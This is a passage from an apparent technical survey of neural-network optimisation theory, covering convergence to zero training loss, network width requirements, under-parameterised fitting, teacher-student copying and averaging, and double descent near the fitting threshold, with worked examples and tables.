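Once a proof guarantees zero loss, the next question is which zero-loss solution training reaches. For regression, Vardi looks for a function R(θ) that gradient flow minimises among all perfect fits. In linear regression, R is the distance from the starting point. This formulation does not apply when there are fewer parameters than constraints (p < Qn) and no perfect fit exists, though training may still favour some imperfect fits over others.

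Even when many perfect fits exist, identifying R does not by itself explain generalisation. Vardi argues that in the linear case standard bounds based on the norm of the weights explain it. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that classical theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, whereas in the newer accounts "simplicity" means some property of the individual solution, such as a low norm, which no theorem links to generalisation. A norm-based bound is informative only if some perfect fit to the data has a small norm, which is an assumption about the task.

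### How wide a network must be

The first proofs required very wide networks. Besides the n⁶ of Du and colleagues, Bowman and Montúfar, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, report a requirement of order n⁷ for a result that also tracks how fast each component of the error shrinks. Eftekhari, Song and Cevher (2019), in *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks*, wrote that existing theory needed the number of weights to grow as n⁸ in general and n² at best. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, proved convergence for smooth activations once √p exceeds n. As of January 2022, the smallest sufficient width that Bowman and Montúfar knew of for regression with arbitrary labels was of order n².

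These results are hard to compare because their assumptions differ. Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, translated several of them into one setting, a ReLU network with random inputs on a sphere and many more examples than input dimensions. The table gives the widths when only the hidden layer is trained, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column uses the earlier case of 10,000 examples with 100 inputs each.

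| Result | Order of the width | With n = 10,000 and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n⁴/d³ | 10¹⁰ |
| Razborov | The larger of n and n⁴/d⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Minimum for fitting arbitrary targets | n/d | 100 |

Razborov also ran experiments on synthetic data and concluded that the theory has much room to improve, possibly almost down to the minimum.

For deep networks with smooth activations, Bombari and colleagues came close to the minimum in a different sense. They prove that gradient descent reaches zero loss when the number of weights between the last two hidden layers exceeds n by a logarithmic factor, so a network may need only about √n neurons. They credit earlier work with optimal results for one hidden layer. Their proof starts from pairs of neurons that cancel each other, as Zhang and colleagues did for narrow networks, and makes the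 output weights very large. It also requires that the layers not widen much with depth.

The logarithmic factor in this theorem is (log n)⁸, which is about 52 million for 10,000 examples. The theorem therefore describes how the requirement grows with n but gives no usable size for a real network. The experiments of Bombari and colleagues are more encouraging. In four-layer ReLU networks, the final loss fell from 1 to 0 as the layer widths passed the order of √n.

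A network can fit its training data with very few neurons if the inputs have very high dimension. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that, for n training examples of dimension d, a width of order log n is enough for convergence to zero loss if d is at least of order n². Random inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so fitting one example barely affects the fit to the others. The loss keeps falling as long as each example has at least one active neuron whose output weight has the right sign.

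A random neuron meets this condition for a given example with probability 1/4. With n examples and m neurons, the chance that some example has no such neuron is at most n(3/4)ᵐ, which is below ε once m reaches 4 log(n/ε). Dana and colleagues show that an example that starts with such a neuron always keeps at least one, provided that each output weight starts at least as large as the length of its neuron's input weights. They note that the default settings of PyTorch, a common software library for training networks, rarely satisfy this requirement on the weights.

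Even a network with few neurons has many parameters here. With 1,000 examples, d must be of order one million, so a single neuron has far more weights than there are constraints.

Classification can require fewer than one parameter per example. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) recounts a 2020 result by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky in which the width grows only as a power of log n under the logistic loss. If d is fixed, p then grows more slowly than n. Bombari and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that classification has to satisfy inequalities rather than equations. The labels must still have some structure, because such a network can't reproduce most labellings of many points.

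### Networks that hardly change

Critics of this theory object that real networks train successfully at sizes far below those in the proofs. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi observed that networks often seem to fit their data once p exceeds n by a constant factor. The theorems give sufficient widths, so success at smaller widths doesn't contradict them, but they don't explain why those smaller networks succeed.

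A deeper objection is that the kernel proof can't explain how training discovers useful features, the quantities that the hidden neurons compute from the input. In the proof, the hidden weights barely move and few neurons switch on or off. The network therefore behaves almost like a linear model whose features come from the random starting weights, and training only learns how to combine them.

Razborov finds this criticism partly justified, but defends the work as a manageable special case in which mathematicians can develop tools. He adds that, for regression, the evidence of convergence outside this regime was fragmentary or experimental. Dana and colleagues have since proved convergence for starting weights of any scale, but only in high dimensions.

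Another group of proofs makes the width infinite, which allows the hidden weights to move far. The main result, described in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026), is that if the starting neurons densely cover the whole parameter space, gradient flow can converge only to global minimisers of the training loss. The paper extends this to common smooth activations such as GELU and to a single attention layer, a component of language models. These proofs permit feature learning, but the networks still have more parameters than any finite dataset has constraints.

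### How lopsided the literature is

Several researchers have described this imbalance. Bowman and Montúfar write that the kernel "has become synonymous with polynomially wide networks" in which it stays positive definite throughout training. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, say that the literature mostly assumes that training converges to a global minimum. They doubt that this assumption holds for diffusion-based image generators or for language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

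Neither pair counted papers, and both had reason to stress the neglect because they were introducing work on a neglected case. Razborov had no such reason, since his own theorems concern over-parameterised networks, but he joked that wonder at these networks' ability to generalise appears in "at least every other paper on the theory of deep learning".

Besides the classical bounds, the main exceptions come from statistical physics and random-matrix theory. Researchers in these fields often let the number of examples and the size of the model grow together at a fixed ratio. Because the ratio can lie on either side of the fitting threshold, one calculation covers both regimes. Cover's count, with its sharp drop near n = 2d, is an early example. Hastie and colleagues treat least squares similarly, with d/n below or above 1. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) studies optimal learning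 in a fully connected network near interpolation. These calculations usually assume random inputs and describe the typical outcome for very large systems, so they do not guarantee a result for a particular dataset.

Some recent proofs about gradient descent also avoid over-parameterisation by guaranteeing a small loss instead of a perfect fit. In *Optimization and generalization analysis for two-layer physics-informed neural networks without over-parametrization*, Zeng and Gu (2025) study networks trained to solve differential equations. They prove that stochastic gradient descent brings both the training loss and the expected loss below a constant times ε if the width exceeds a threshold that depends on ε and the problem but not on the number of examples, n. The number of examples can therefore far exceed the number of parameters. The proof requires assumptions about the target function,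 and for any fixed width the guaranteed bound on the loss stays above zero.

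## What a network learns when it cannot fit every example

A network with fewer parameters than constraints usually has some error left after training. The amount depends on which outputs the network can produce and on whether gradient descent finds the best of them.

### The error that training leaves behind

As shown earlier, gradient flow can move the training outputs only in the directions that JJᵀ can produce, called its range. *On non-approximability of zero loss global L² minimizers by gradient descent* (Chen and Muñoz Ewald, 2023) splits the training errors into a part inside the range and a part r⊥ perpendicular to it. Training is stationary where the part inside the range is zero, so the training loss there is |r⊥|²/n.

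In the earlier example with one weight and three examples, r⊥ is (3, 6, −5)/14, which gives the final loss of 5/42. The range is fixed in that example, as in any linear model, so the starting errors determine the final loss. In a network, the range changes during training, and the final loss can depend on where training starts.

A toy model with one parameter θ shows how gradient flow can fail to fit examples that the model is able to fit. Its outputs on two training examples are θ and θ², and the targets are 1.5 and 2.25, so θ = 1.5 fits both. At θ = −1, the errors are −2.5 and −1.25, and J, the column of derivatives of the outputs with respect to θ, is (1, −2). The errors are perpendicular to J, since −2.5 + 2.5 = 0, so gradient flow stops. This point is a local minimum with an average squared error of about 3.9, and every run that starts below θ = −0.5 converges to it.

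Under gradient flow, the loss always converges, because it never rises and can't become negative, but the parameters may not reach a stationary point. Chen and Muñoz Ewald give the example of a single output θ/(θ² + 1) with target 0. Here θ converges to 0 if it starts between −1 and 1, but grows without limit if it starts above 1, although the loss still falls to zero.

### Why exact fits are rare

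The dimension count given earlier shows that the outputs an under-parameterised network can produce have zero volume, and Chen and Moore conclude that such a network cannot fit generic training data exactly. In the toy model, these outputs form a parabola, the set of pairs whose second number is the square of the first. A pair of targets drawn at random from the plane has zero probability of lying exactly on that curve.

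Chen and Muñoz Ewald conclude that an under-parameterised ReLU network cannot fit its training data with zero loss if the inputs are generic, which they define informally as highly random and unstructured. Their condition concerns the inputs because they study classification, where each of the Q classes has one fixed target vector. The proof relies on this condition to ensure that some error lies in the perpendicular directions, since the existence of those directions does not by itself prevent the error from being zero.

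Madden's theorem, described earlier, shows that an under-parameterised network with smooth activations can fit almost no lists of targets, whatever the inputs. But class labels take only a few values, so a list of labels may be one of the exceptions.

Luo and colleagues prove a result about analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point (tanh is one, but ReLU isn't). Suppose that the network and the rule behind the data are both analytic, and that no choice of parameters makes the network match the rule everywhere. If there are more examples than parameters, the result implies that arbitrarily small shifts of the inputs can make it impossible for the network to fit every example.

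### Clustered data

This conclusion need not hold for ReLU networks, because a ReLU neuron's output is constant wherever the neuron is inactive. In *Geometric structure of deep learning networks and construction of global L² minimizers*, Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023) use this property to fit any number of examples exactly, provided that the inputs of each class form a tight cluster well away from the others. Each hidden layer shrinks one cluster to a single point and keeps the others intact.

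A version with one input and two classes is small enough to check by hand. Inputs between 0 and 1 have target 0, and inputs between 3 and 4 have target 1. The network has two hidden layers with one ReLU neuron in each:

h = σ(x − 1)

g = σ(2 − h)

f(x) = 1 − g/2

| Input x | h | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |
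| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first neuron sends the whole first cluster to 0. The second neuron sends the whole second cluster to 0 and moves the first cluster, now a single point, to 2. The output layer then has only two points to fit, so the network fits a million such examples exactly with only six parameters.

The fit stays perfect wherever the inputs lie within their clusters, but it requires special targets. If each target carried a little independent random noise, six parameters could not fit seven examples exactly. The network also gives the right output for any new input from either cluster, so here it has zero training loss and generalises well.

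With more input dimensions, cones replace the intervals. A layer's weights and biases define two opposite cones that share a tip. The layer sends every point in the backward cone to the tip and leaves every point in the forward cone unchanged, apart from an invertible linear change of coordinates. Chen and Muñoz Ewald call this operation a truncation map. To isolate a class, they point the forward cone from near that class's mean towards the centre of all the class means.

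The construction requires every input to lie within a distance δ of its class mean, where δ is less than a quarter of the distance from any class mean to the centre. For each class mean, a cone with its apex there and an opening angle below 180 degrees must contain the balls of radius 4δ around all the other means. The class means must also be linearly independent, so there cannot be more classes than input dimensions. After Q hidden layers, only Q points remain, and solving a linear system gives the output layer that maps them to the Q targets.

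This first construction assumed as many input dimensions as classes. *Interpretable global minima of deep ReLU neural networks on sequentially separable data* (Chen and Muñoz Ewald, 2024) allows more input dimensions than classes, and shows that Q(d + Q²) weights are enough for d input dimensions and Q classes. With 100 input dimensions and ten classes, that is 2,000 weights, plus 110 biases. Ten thousand examples would impose 100,000 constraints, and even ten million examples would not require a larger network.

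Chen and Muñoz Ewald also replace tight clusters with a weaker condition, which they call sequential linear separability. It requires an order in which the layers can deal with the classes one at a time. At each step, a flat boundary must separate the current class from all the classes still to come and from the single points that replaced the earlier ones. They draw an arrangement of three classes for which only one order works. The hidden layers for such data are as wide as the input, which makes the network larger, but its size still does not depend on n.

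*Geometric structure of shallow neural networks and constructive L² cost minimization* (Chen and Muñoz Ewald, 2023) proves an upper bound on the smallest possible training loss of a network with one hidden layer. The bound depends on how widely the inputs spread around their class means, relative to the means themselves. Suppose each target has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the coordinates are chosen so that the class means are perpendicular and have length 1. If no input deviates from its class mean by more than 0.1 in the directions that the means span, some network with d hidden neurons has a training loss of at most 0.01, for any number of examples. The network in the proof acts as a linear map on the training inputs, so a linear model would satisfy the same bound, and the low loss is due to the structure of the data rather than the hidden layer.

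### Poor minima on clustered data

Training may not find a zero-loss fit even when one exists. In the six-parameter example, if both hidden neurons are active on every training input, the output is a straight-line function of x over the whole training set. If the examples are spread evenly over the two clusters, the best straight line leaves an average squared error of about 0.009. A network that has reached this line is at a local minimum, because small changes in the parameters keep both neurons active and can only produce other straight lines. Other values of the same six parameters fit every example.

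Chen and Muñoz Ewald prove a general version for networks with Q inputs, Q classes and Q hidden layers of Q neurons. In their construction, each layer can collapse its class or leave it unchanged, which gives 2^Q combinations. Only the combination that collapses every class has zero loss. The other 2^Q − 1 correspond to local minima with positive loss, so there are 1,023 of these for ten classes. Each is a continuous family of equally good networks, because the biases can vary within a range without changing the loss. The proof does not rule out other local minima.

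The construction also doesn't show how often training ends at one of these minima, since it doesn't use gradient descent. Chen and Muñoz Ewald cite later work by Chen that obtains zero-loss networks by gradient flow, again for clustered data. Experiments on neural collapse, which they also cite, provide some indirect evidence that real training can collapse classes. In these experiments, the variation within each class disappears from a network's internal representation as training approaches zero loss.

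### Copying and averaging

For data without such structure, even the best available network fits imperfectly. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) study this best network when a target network generates the data and the student network has fewer neurons than the target. A student neuron could copy one target neuron exactly or approximate a group of them.

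The student has m hidden neurons and the target has k, with m < k, and neither network has biases. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the loss is the population loss, so the results describe the limits of the student, not the effects of a small sample. The main results use the activation erf, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, much like tanh. The target's input weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and its output weights are all 1, so every target neuron contributes equally.

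A student with one neuron has to average. Şimşek and colleagues prove that, at any stationary point where its weights are not zero, its input weights point along the sum of all the target's weight vectors or in the opposite direction. This holds for erf, tanh, the sigmoid, ReLU and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. For erf they also find the exact optimum. The output weight is k, the input weight vector has length 1/√(2k − 1), and the loss is

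L(k) = (2/π)[k arcsin(1/2) − k² arcsin(1/(2k))]

If k = 1, the student copies the target and the loss is zero.

With several student neurons, one can divide the target neurons into groups and set one student neuron to the one-neuron optimum for each group. A student neuron whose group contains only one target neuron is a copy of that neuron. For erf, Şimşek and colleagues prove that every such arrangement is a stationary point. The groups don't interact, because their weight vectors are perpendicular and erf is odd (σ(−z) = −σ(z)), so the total loss is the sum of the groups' losses, plus 1/3 for each target neuron that no student neuron covers.

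The table gives the losses for three student neurons and five target neurons.

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Two copies, and one neuron that averages three target neurons | 0.041 |
| One copy, and two neurons that average two target neurons each | 0.046 |
| Three copies, with two target neurons left out | 0.667 |

A student that always outputs zero would have a loss of 5/3, and the best arrangement reduces this loss by about 98%. The averaging neuron in that arrangement has output weight 3, so its output can range from −3 to 3, like the sum of three target neurons. Its input weight vector is (v₃ + v₄ + v₅)/√15, or about 0.26 in each of the three target directions.

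The formula for L gives a loss of 0 for a group of one target neuron, 0.023 for two, 0.041 for three and 0.057 for four. After the second, each additional target neuron adds less than the one before, so the total loss is lower when one student neuron does all the averaging than when several average smaller groups. Şimşek and colleagues prove that, for every m < k, the best copy-average arrangement has m − 1 student neurons copying one target neuron each and the last averaging the remaining k − m + 1.

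*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes 50 students that each had ten neurons, more than the target, and reached an essentially perfect fit. Each of their 500 neurons either copied a target neuron or belonged to a group whose output weights cancelled, so none had to average different target neurons.

### What gradient flow finds

The proof ranks only the copy-average arrangements, so some other network might have a lower loss. Şimşek and colleagues therefore simulated gradient flow from 20 random starting points for each pair of widths. For students with 8, 12 and 16 neurons, the result depended on the ratio of student neurons to target neurons.

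| Ratio m/k | Where gradient flow ended | Loss relative to the best copy-average arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | The best copy-average arrangement, in every run | Equal |
| About 0.46 to 0.6 | That arrangement or near-copies | Equal or higher |
| About 0.6 to 0.75 | Near-copies, in every run | Higher |
| Above about 0.75 | Near-copies, in every run | Slightly lower |

In the solutions listed as near-copies, each student neuron approximately copies a different target neuron. With eight student neurons and nine target neurons, eight exact copies would leave a loss of 0.333, while the best copy-average arrangement has a loss of 0.023. Near-copies have a loss slightly lower than 0.023, so their small deviations from exact copying remove almost all of the loss caused by the missing neuron.

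For ratios between about 0.6 and 0.75, every run ended with a higher loss than a solution whose weights are known exactly. More random starts of the same kind might not have helped, since all 20 led to the same type of solution. Above 0.75, gradient flow reached a lower loss than the best copy-average arrangement, so that arrangement cannot be the global minimum there. Şimşek and colleagues found numerically that it can turn from a minimum into a saddle point when the student grows while the gap between the two widths stays fixed. This explains why gradient flow moves away from it.

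They conjecture that the best copy-average arrangement is the global minimum when the student is small enough relative to the target. If so, L(k − m + 1) is the exact error of the best possible student. The experiments are consistent with the conjecture, but there is no proof for students with more than one neuron.

There is less theory for ReLU. The one-neuron optimum has an exact formula, but combining such neurons does not generally give a stationary point, because the groups interact. Gradient flow still produced similar networks. Students with four neurons ended with near-copies for a five-neuron target, but close to three copies and an average for targets of 8 and 16 neurons. Students with 12 neurons ended with near-copies for targets of 16 and 24 neurons, and close to 11 copies and an average for a target of 32. Some ReLU runs failed to converge, and these results describe the lowest-loss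 networks among the runs that converged.

The findings suggest how to initialise distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate a larger target network. Şimşek and colleagues recommend starting with copies of different target neurons when the student is nearly as wide as the target. For a much smaller student, they recommend starting with one averaging neuron and copies for the rest. They leave open whether this works for other input distributions or for targets whose neurons overlap or have unequal output weights. Real networks are likely to differ in these ways, and one would then also have to choose which neurons to copy.

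### When a large enough network still fails

A student network with as many neurons as its target can copy all of them, but training may not find that solution. Şimşek and colleagues note that Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir found gradient descent getting stuck in poor local minima in ReLU networks of this size.

Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, prove a related result for classification with a single input. A ReLU network with r hidden neurons determines the labels by the sign of its output, so the label changes at most r times along the line. A student with r neurons can make the population loss as small as desired. Yet for a student with αr neurons, where α is at least 1, they construct a target and an input distribution for which gradient flow often fails. With probability at least 1/4 over the random starting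 weights, the population loss remains at least

(1 − 0.75α)/4

however long training lasts and however many examples there are. For a student exactly as wide as the target, the bound is 0.0625. It falls to zero at α = 4/3, so the theorem shows that a width of about 1.3r is necessary for reliable training.

A calculation with inactive neurons gives the same factor of 0.75. If all the inputs are positive, a ReLU neuron whose input weight and bias both start negative is inactive on every example, and gradient flow never changes it. If the starting values are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a quarter of the neurons start this way on average, so a student needs about 4r/3 neurons to have r that can learn. Training on more positive inputs would not activate these neurons, because their random starting values make them inactive on all such inputs.

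This is a worst-case result about a specially built target. It guarantees failure in only a quarter of runs, so it doesn't rule out success after a few restarts. It also doesn't show that 1.3r neurons are enough.

Safran and colleagues prove that a much larger width is enough. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this width is inversely proportional to the length of the shortest interval on which the label stays the same, and it does not depend on n. However, the constant is large. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and a ten-neuron target divides this range into 11 equal intervals, the formula gives a width of about 286,000 neurons for a 95% chance of success, whereas the lower bound is 13. The hidden weights must also start very large, and the output weights very small.

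A student of that size has about 859,000 parameters. When gradient flow trains it on a million examples, with high probability it classifies them all correctly, even though it has fewer parameters than examples. It can do this because the label changes only ten times along the line, however many examples there are.

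## Test error on both sides of the fitting threshold

As a network grows, its final training loss on a given dataset falls, reaching zero at the fitting threshold. In many experiments, the error on new data falls at first, rises to a peak near the threshold and then falls again. Exact formulas for least squares show the same pattern, and an analogy with packed grains extends part of the explanation to deep networks.

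### The least-squares formulas

Suppose that a linear model has p inputs, each an independent standard normal number, and that every target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus normal noise with variance σ². Training starts from zero, so it ends at the ordinary least-squares solution if p < n and at the smallest-norm perfect fit if p > n. The noise in new targets costs any model an expected squared error of σ². The noise in the training targets also distorts the weights, which adds on average

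σ²p / (n − p − 1) if p ≤ n − 2

σ²n / (p − n − 1) if p ≥ n + 2

Above the threshold, the formula also has a bias term, |β|²(1 − n/p), where β is the list of true weights. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove these formulas for every n and p in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. They credit the case below the threshold to Leo Breiman and David Freedman. With 100 examples, the formulas give the following values.

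| Weights p | Error due to training noise | Bias term |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02σ² | 0 |
| 90 | 10σ² | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1σ² | 0.09\|β\|² |
| 200 | 1.01σ² | 0.5\|β\|² |

At 99, 100 and 101 weights the expected error is infinite, although any single dataset gives a finite error.

The peak arises because the inputs become hard to tell apart. Each weight multiplies one column of the table X, which lists the values of one input across the examples. Least squares can estimate that weight only from the part of the column that is perpendicular to all the other columns, and the variance of the estimate is σ² divided by the squared length of that part. With 90 weights and 100 examples, the other 89 columns leave only 11 dimensions for the perpendicular part, and the variance averages σ²/9 per weight, or 10σ² summed over all 90. With 99 weights, only two dimensions remain, and the length of the perpendicular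 part is close to zero often enough to make the average variance infinite.

Above the threshold, the rows of X matter instead. To fit the noise in one example without disturbing the fit to the others, the weights must move along the part of its input perpendicular to the other inputs. The shorter this part is, the further the weights have to move. With 110 weights, this part again has 11 dimensions, so each of the 100 examples adds σ²/9 to the test error on average. With 200 weights, it has 101 dimensions, and each example adds σ²/99.

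The bias term comes from the part of the true weights β that lies outside the span of the inputs, which training from zero weights can't reach. A random n-dimensional span captures on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of β.

### When more inputs help

In the table, the model with 200 weights has no advantage over the one with 50, because both include every input that the true rule uses. A larger model can do better if the smaller one leaves out relevant inputs. In this setting the omitted inputs act as extra noise, so Belkin and colleagues replace σ² in the formulas with σ² plus the squared length of the omitted weights.

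The paper plots a case with 40 training examples and a true rule that uses 100 inputs, with |β|² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The next table gives the total expected error from the paper's formulas. In one column, the model adds inputs in random order. In the other, it adds those with the largest true weights first, with squared weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

| Inputs in the model | Random order | Largest weights first |
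|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| 42 | 25.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When inputs are added in random order, the model with all 100 is the best, and every under-parameterised model is worse than one that always predicts zero. When the inputs with the largest weights are added first, the best model has 14 inputs and less than a fifth of the full model's error. The over-parameterised model therefore has an advantage only when we don't know which inputs matter. *Double Descent* (2024), a statistician's account of linear models, similarly argues that to see the second descent "you need some dross among the sequence of models", and that the error falls again because the later models include useful terms that the earlier ones lacked.

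### Double descent

Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. The first descent and the rise reflect the classical trade-off between missing real patterns and fitting noise. The second descent begins beyond the threshold, where training loss stays at zero while error on new data falls. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that the physicist Manfred Opper had described the effect about three decades earlier.

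One of the 2019 experiments used 10,000 MNIST images and a model that computes fixed random features of each image and trains only the output weights. Lafon and Thomas (2021) report in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* that the model's fitting threshold is at 10,000 features. Each feature has ten output weights, one per digit, so at the threshold the model has 100,000 trainable parameters, equal to the number of constraints (p = Qn).

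The two regimes are much easier to see in models with fixed features than in neural networks, according to *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022). For networks, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues therefore replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with nearly zero training error. They conjectured that raising this complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise test error when the two are close.

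A weaker penalty on the weights also raises the complexity, as does longer training, so the test error can peak while a single network is being trained. Lafon and Thomas illustrate this with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. The conjecture is informal because it doesn't define how far the complexity must be from n for its predictions to apply.

Test error also depends on which layer is trained. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, calculate the expected error of networks with one hidden layer when the number of training examples n, the input dimension d and the number of neurons m all grow in proportion. If only the output weights are trained, training noise adds σ²m/(n − m) to the error below the threshold. This is the least-squares formula for large n with m in place of p, and the error peaks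 at m = n.

If only the hidden weights are trained, the peak at m = n disappears. For Gaussian inputs, a linear target rule, a suitable smooth activation and very small starting weights, the trained network has the same error as least squares on the raw inputs, whatever its width. The calculation assumes that d and m both grow in proportion to n, so the number of hidden weights grows as n² and the networks are all heavily over-parameterised. It therefore cannot rule out a peak at p = n.

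### Training as a packing problem

In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) use physics to give a more general account of the threshold. They compare training a classifier to packing grains that repel each other only on contact. At low density the grains can all stay apart, so the energy of the packing is zero. Above a critical density they have to touch, and the packing jams into a solid. The classifier's parameters correspond to the positions of the grains, the examples to pairs of grains, and the ratio n/p to the density.

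The comparison is closest for the squared hinge loss. With labels of +1 and −1, let

Δᵢ = 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)

Δᵢ is the amount by which the output on example i falls short of a margin of 1. The loss is the sum of ½Δᵢ² over the examples with positive Δᵢ, divided by n. Only these examples contribute to the loss, just as only overlapping grains contribute to the energy of the packing. Training thus becomes a constraint-satisfaction problem, in which the loss is zero exactly when all n inequalities Δᵢ ≤ 0 hold.

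The hinge loss works about as well in practice as the more common cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR-10, a strong image network had a test error of 3.6% to 3.8% with the hinge loss and 3.7% with cross-entropy.

### Two bounds on the threshold

Let p be the effective parameter count, which was close to the actual count in the networks tested. Let p\* be the fitting threshold, and let u be the number of examples that still violate their inequality after training.

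One bound comes from counting constraints. As a network grows towards p\* from below, its final loss shrinks to zero, so Δᵢ shrinks to zero on every example that still violates its inequality. At the threshold these u examples impose u equations, Δᵢ = 0. Such a system normally has a solution only if it has no more equations than parameters:

u ≤ p\*

The other bound comes from asking when a minimum with positive loss can be stable. At a minimum of a smooth function, the curvature can't be negative in any direction. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is a sum H₀ + H₁:

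H₀ = (1/n) Σ ∇Δᵢ∇Δᵢᵀ

H₁ = (1/n) Σ Δᵢ∇²Δᵢ

Both sums run over the u violating examples. H₀ is positive semi-definite and has rank at most u, so it is zero on a space of at least p − u dimensions. Suppose H₁ has negative curvature on a space of q dimensions. If q > u, the dimensions of the two spaces add up to more than p, so the spaces share a direction. Along that direction H₀ is zero and H₁ is negative, so the loss can still fall and the point isn't a minimum.

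A minimum with positive loss therefore needs u ≥ q. Since u can't exceed n, it also needs q ≤ n. If q is a fixed fraction C of p, no such minimum exists once p > n/C, which gives

p\* ≤ n/C

For tanh networks near the threshold, Geiger and colleagues measured C as about 0.43, so the bound is about 2.3 parameters per example.

ReLU networks need a correction because their loss has kinks. The function |x| − x², for example, has negative curvature on both sides of zero, but its kink makes zero a local minimum. In a ReLU network, kinks can stabilise directions in the same way. C is about 1/2 for these networks, and near the threshold the number of directions with kinks is roughly a fifth to a quarter of p. Subtracting a quarter from a half leaves u ≥ p/4, and hence

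p\* ≤ 4n

which is the limit of four parameters per example mentioned earlier.

The steps have different standing.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| u ≤ p\* | Assumes that the constraints are independent |
| u ≥ q at a smooth minimum | Proved, by the linear algebra above |
| q stays a fixed fraction of p in large networks | Conjectured in general |
| The fraction is 1/2 for ReLU | A non-rigorous symmetry argument for random data, supported by measurements |
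| Kinks stabilise at most about a quarter of the directions | Measured |

The bound of 4n is therefore a well-supported but unproven prediction. It does not apply in some cases, such as when identical inputs have different labels or when a network's starting weights leave a whole layer inactive.

### Random labels and handwritten digits

To locate the threshold, Geiger and colleagues started with a network large enough to fit all the data, then made it narrower at fixed depth until training failed. Their first dataset was random points on a sphere with random labels. The threshold grew almost in proportion to n and depended little on the depth, the input dimension or whether the loss was hinge or cross-entropy.

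For ReLU networks with about 8,000 parameters, the threshold was between 2.8 and 2.9 examples per parameter, or about 0.35 parameters per example. The proposed upper bound is more than ten times as high. These networks could satisfy the margin on nearly 23,000 randomly labelled examples, although they were clearly under-parameterised when parameters are counted against constraints. This is possible because the constraints are inequalities.

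The transition was abrupt. Just below the threshold size, the number of violated inequalities jumped from zero to about 0.75p, which lies between the bounds of p/4 and p. Spigler and colleagues report that in one set of 128 runs, 37 satisfied every example, 74 left more than 0.4p inequalities violated, and few fell in between.

The second dataset was MNIST, with each image reduced to ten numbers and labelled by whether the digit is odd or even. Again the threshold hardly depended on depth, and the number of violations jumped, this time to about 0.5p. But the networks needed far fewer parameters than for random labels, and the number needed grew more slowly with n. Geiger and colleagues could not tell whether this number keeps growing more slowly than n or eventually levels off. If it does level off, a network of fixed size could fit any number of such digits.

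The exact threshold depends on the network and the data, and somewhat on the optimiser and the length of training. Geiger and colleagues take the dependence on training as a sign that networks below the threshold stop at local minima, since the smallest loss a network can achieve does not depend on how it is trained.

### The cusp and early stopping

Spigler and colleagues then measured the test error on the same odd-or-even task. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 images and varied the width from one neuron to 3,000. As the networks grew, the test error fell, rose to a sharp peak, or cusp, at the threshold, and then fell slowly. The threshold was at a different network size for each training set, but the three cusps lined up when the researchers divided the number of parameters by p\*.

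The lowest test error that each network reached at any time during training has no cusp when plotted against network size. Most networks reached this minimum before the end of training, but their test error rose much afterwards only near the threshold. This result shows the most that early stopping could achieve, because the stopping time was chosen using the test error itself. In practice, one would choose it using separate validation data.

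Least squares suggests why stopping early helps there. Under gradient flow, a direction in which XᵀX has eigenvalue λ accumulates an expected error from noise of

(σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²

by time t. If λ = 0.01, this eventually reaches 100σ², but at t = 10 it is only 0.9σ². Near the threshold some eigenvalues are very small. The corresponding directions cause the peak, and they are also the slowest to fit the noise. A penalty on large weights restrains the same directions, and Hastie and colleagues show that the double descent of least squares disappears if one uses the best penalty at each size.

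*Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) reports that double descent occurs if and only if the optimiser finds a minimum with sufficiently low loss. Networks close to the threshold need many iterations before they show a strong peak in test error, so the peak often does not appear in ordinary training. A smooth curve of test error against size is therefore weak evidence that a network is far from its threshold.

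Spigler and colleagues summarise later work by the same group, which attributes the cusp, for the networks in these experiments, to an output function whose norm diverges at the threshold. Test error falls slowly beyond the threshold because the random differences between trained networks shrink. Averaging the outputs of several networks also removes much of this randomness, and the averaged predictor performs best near the threshold, where a single network performs worst.

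### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

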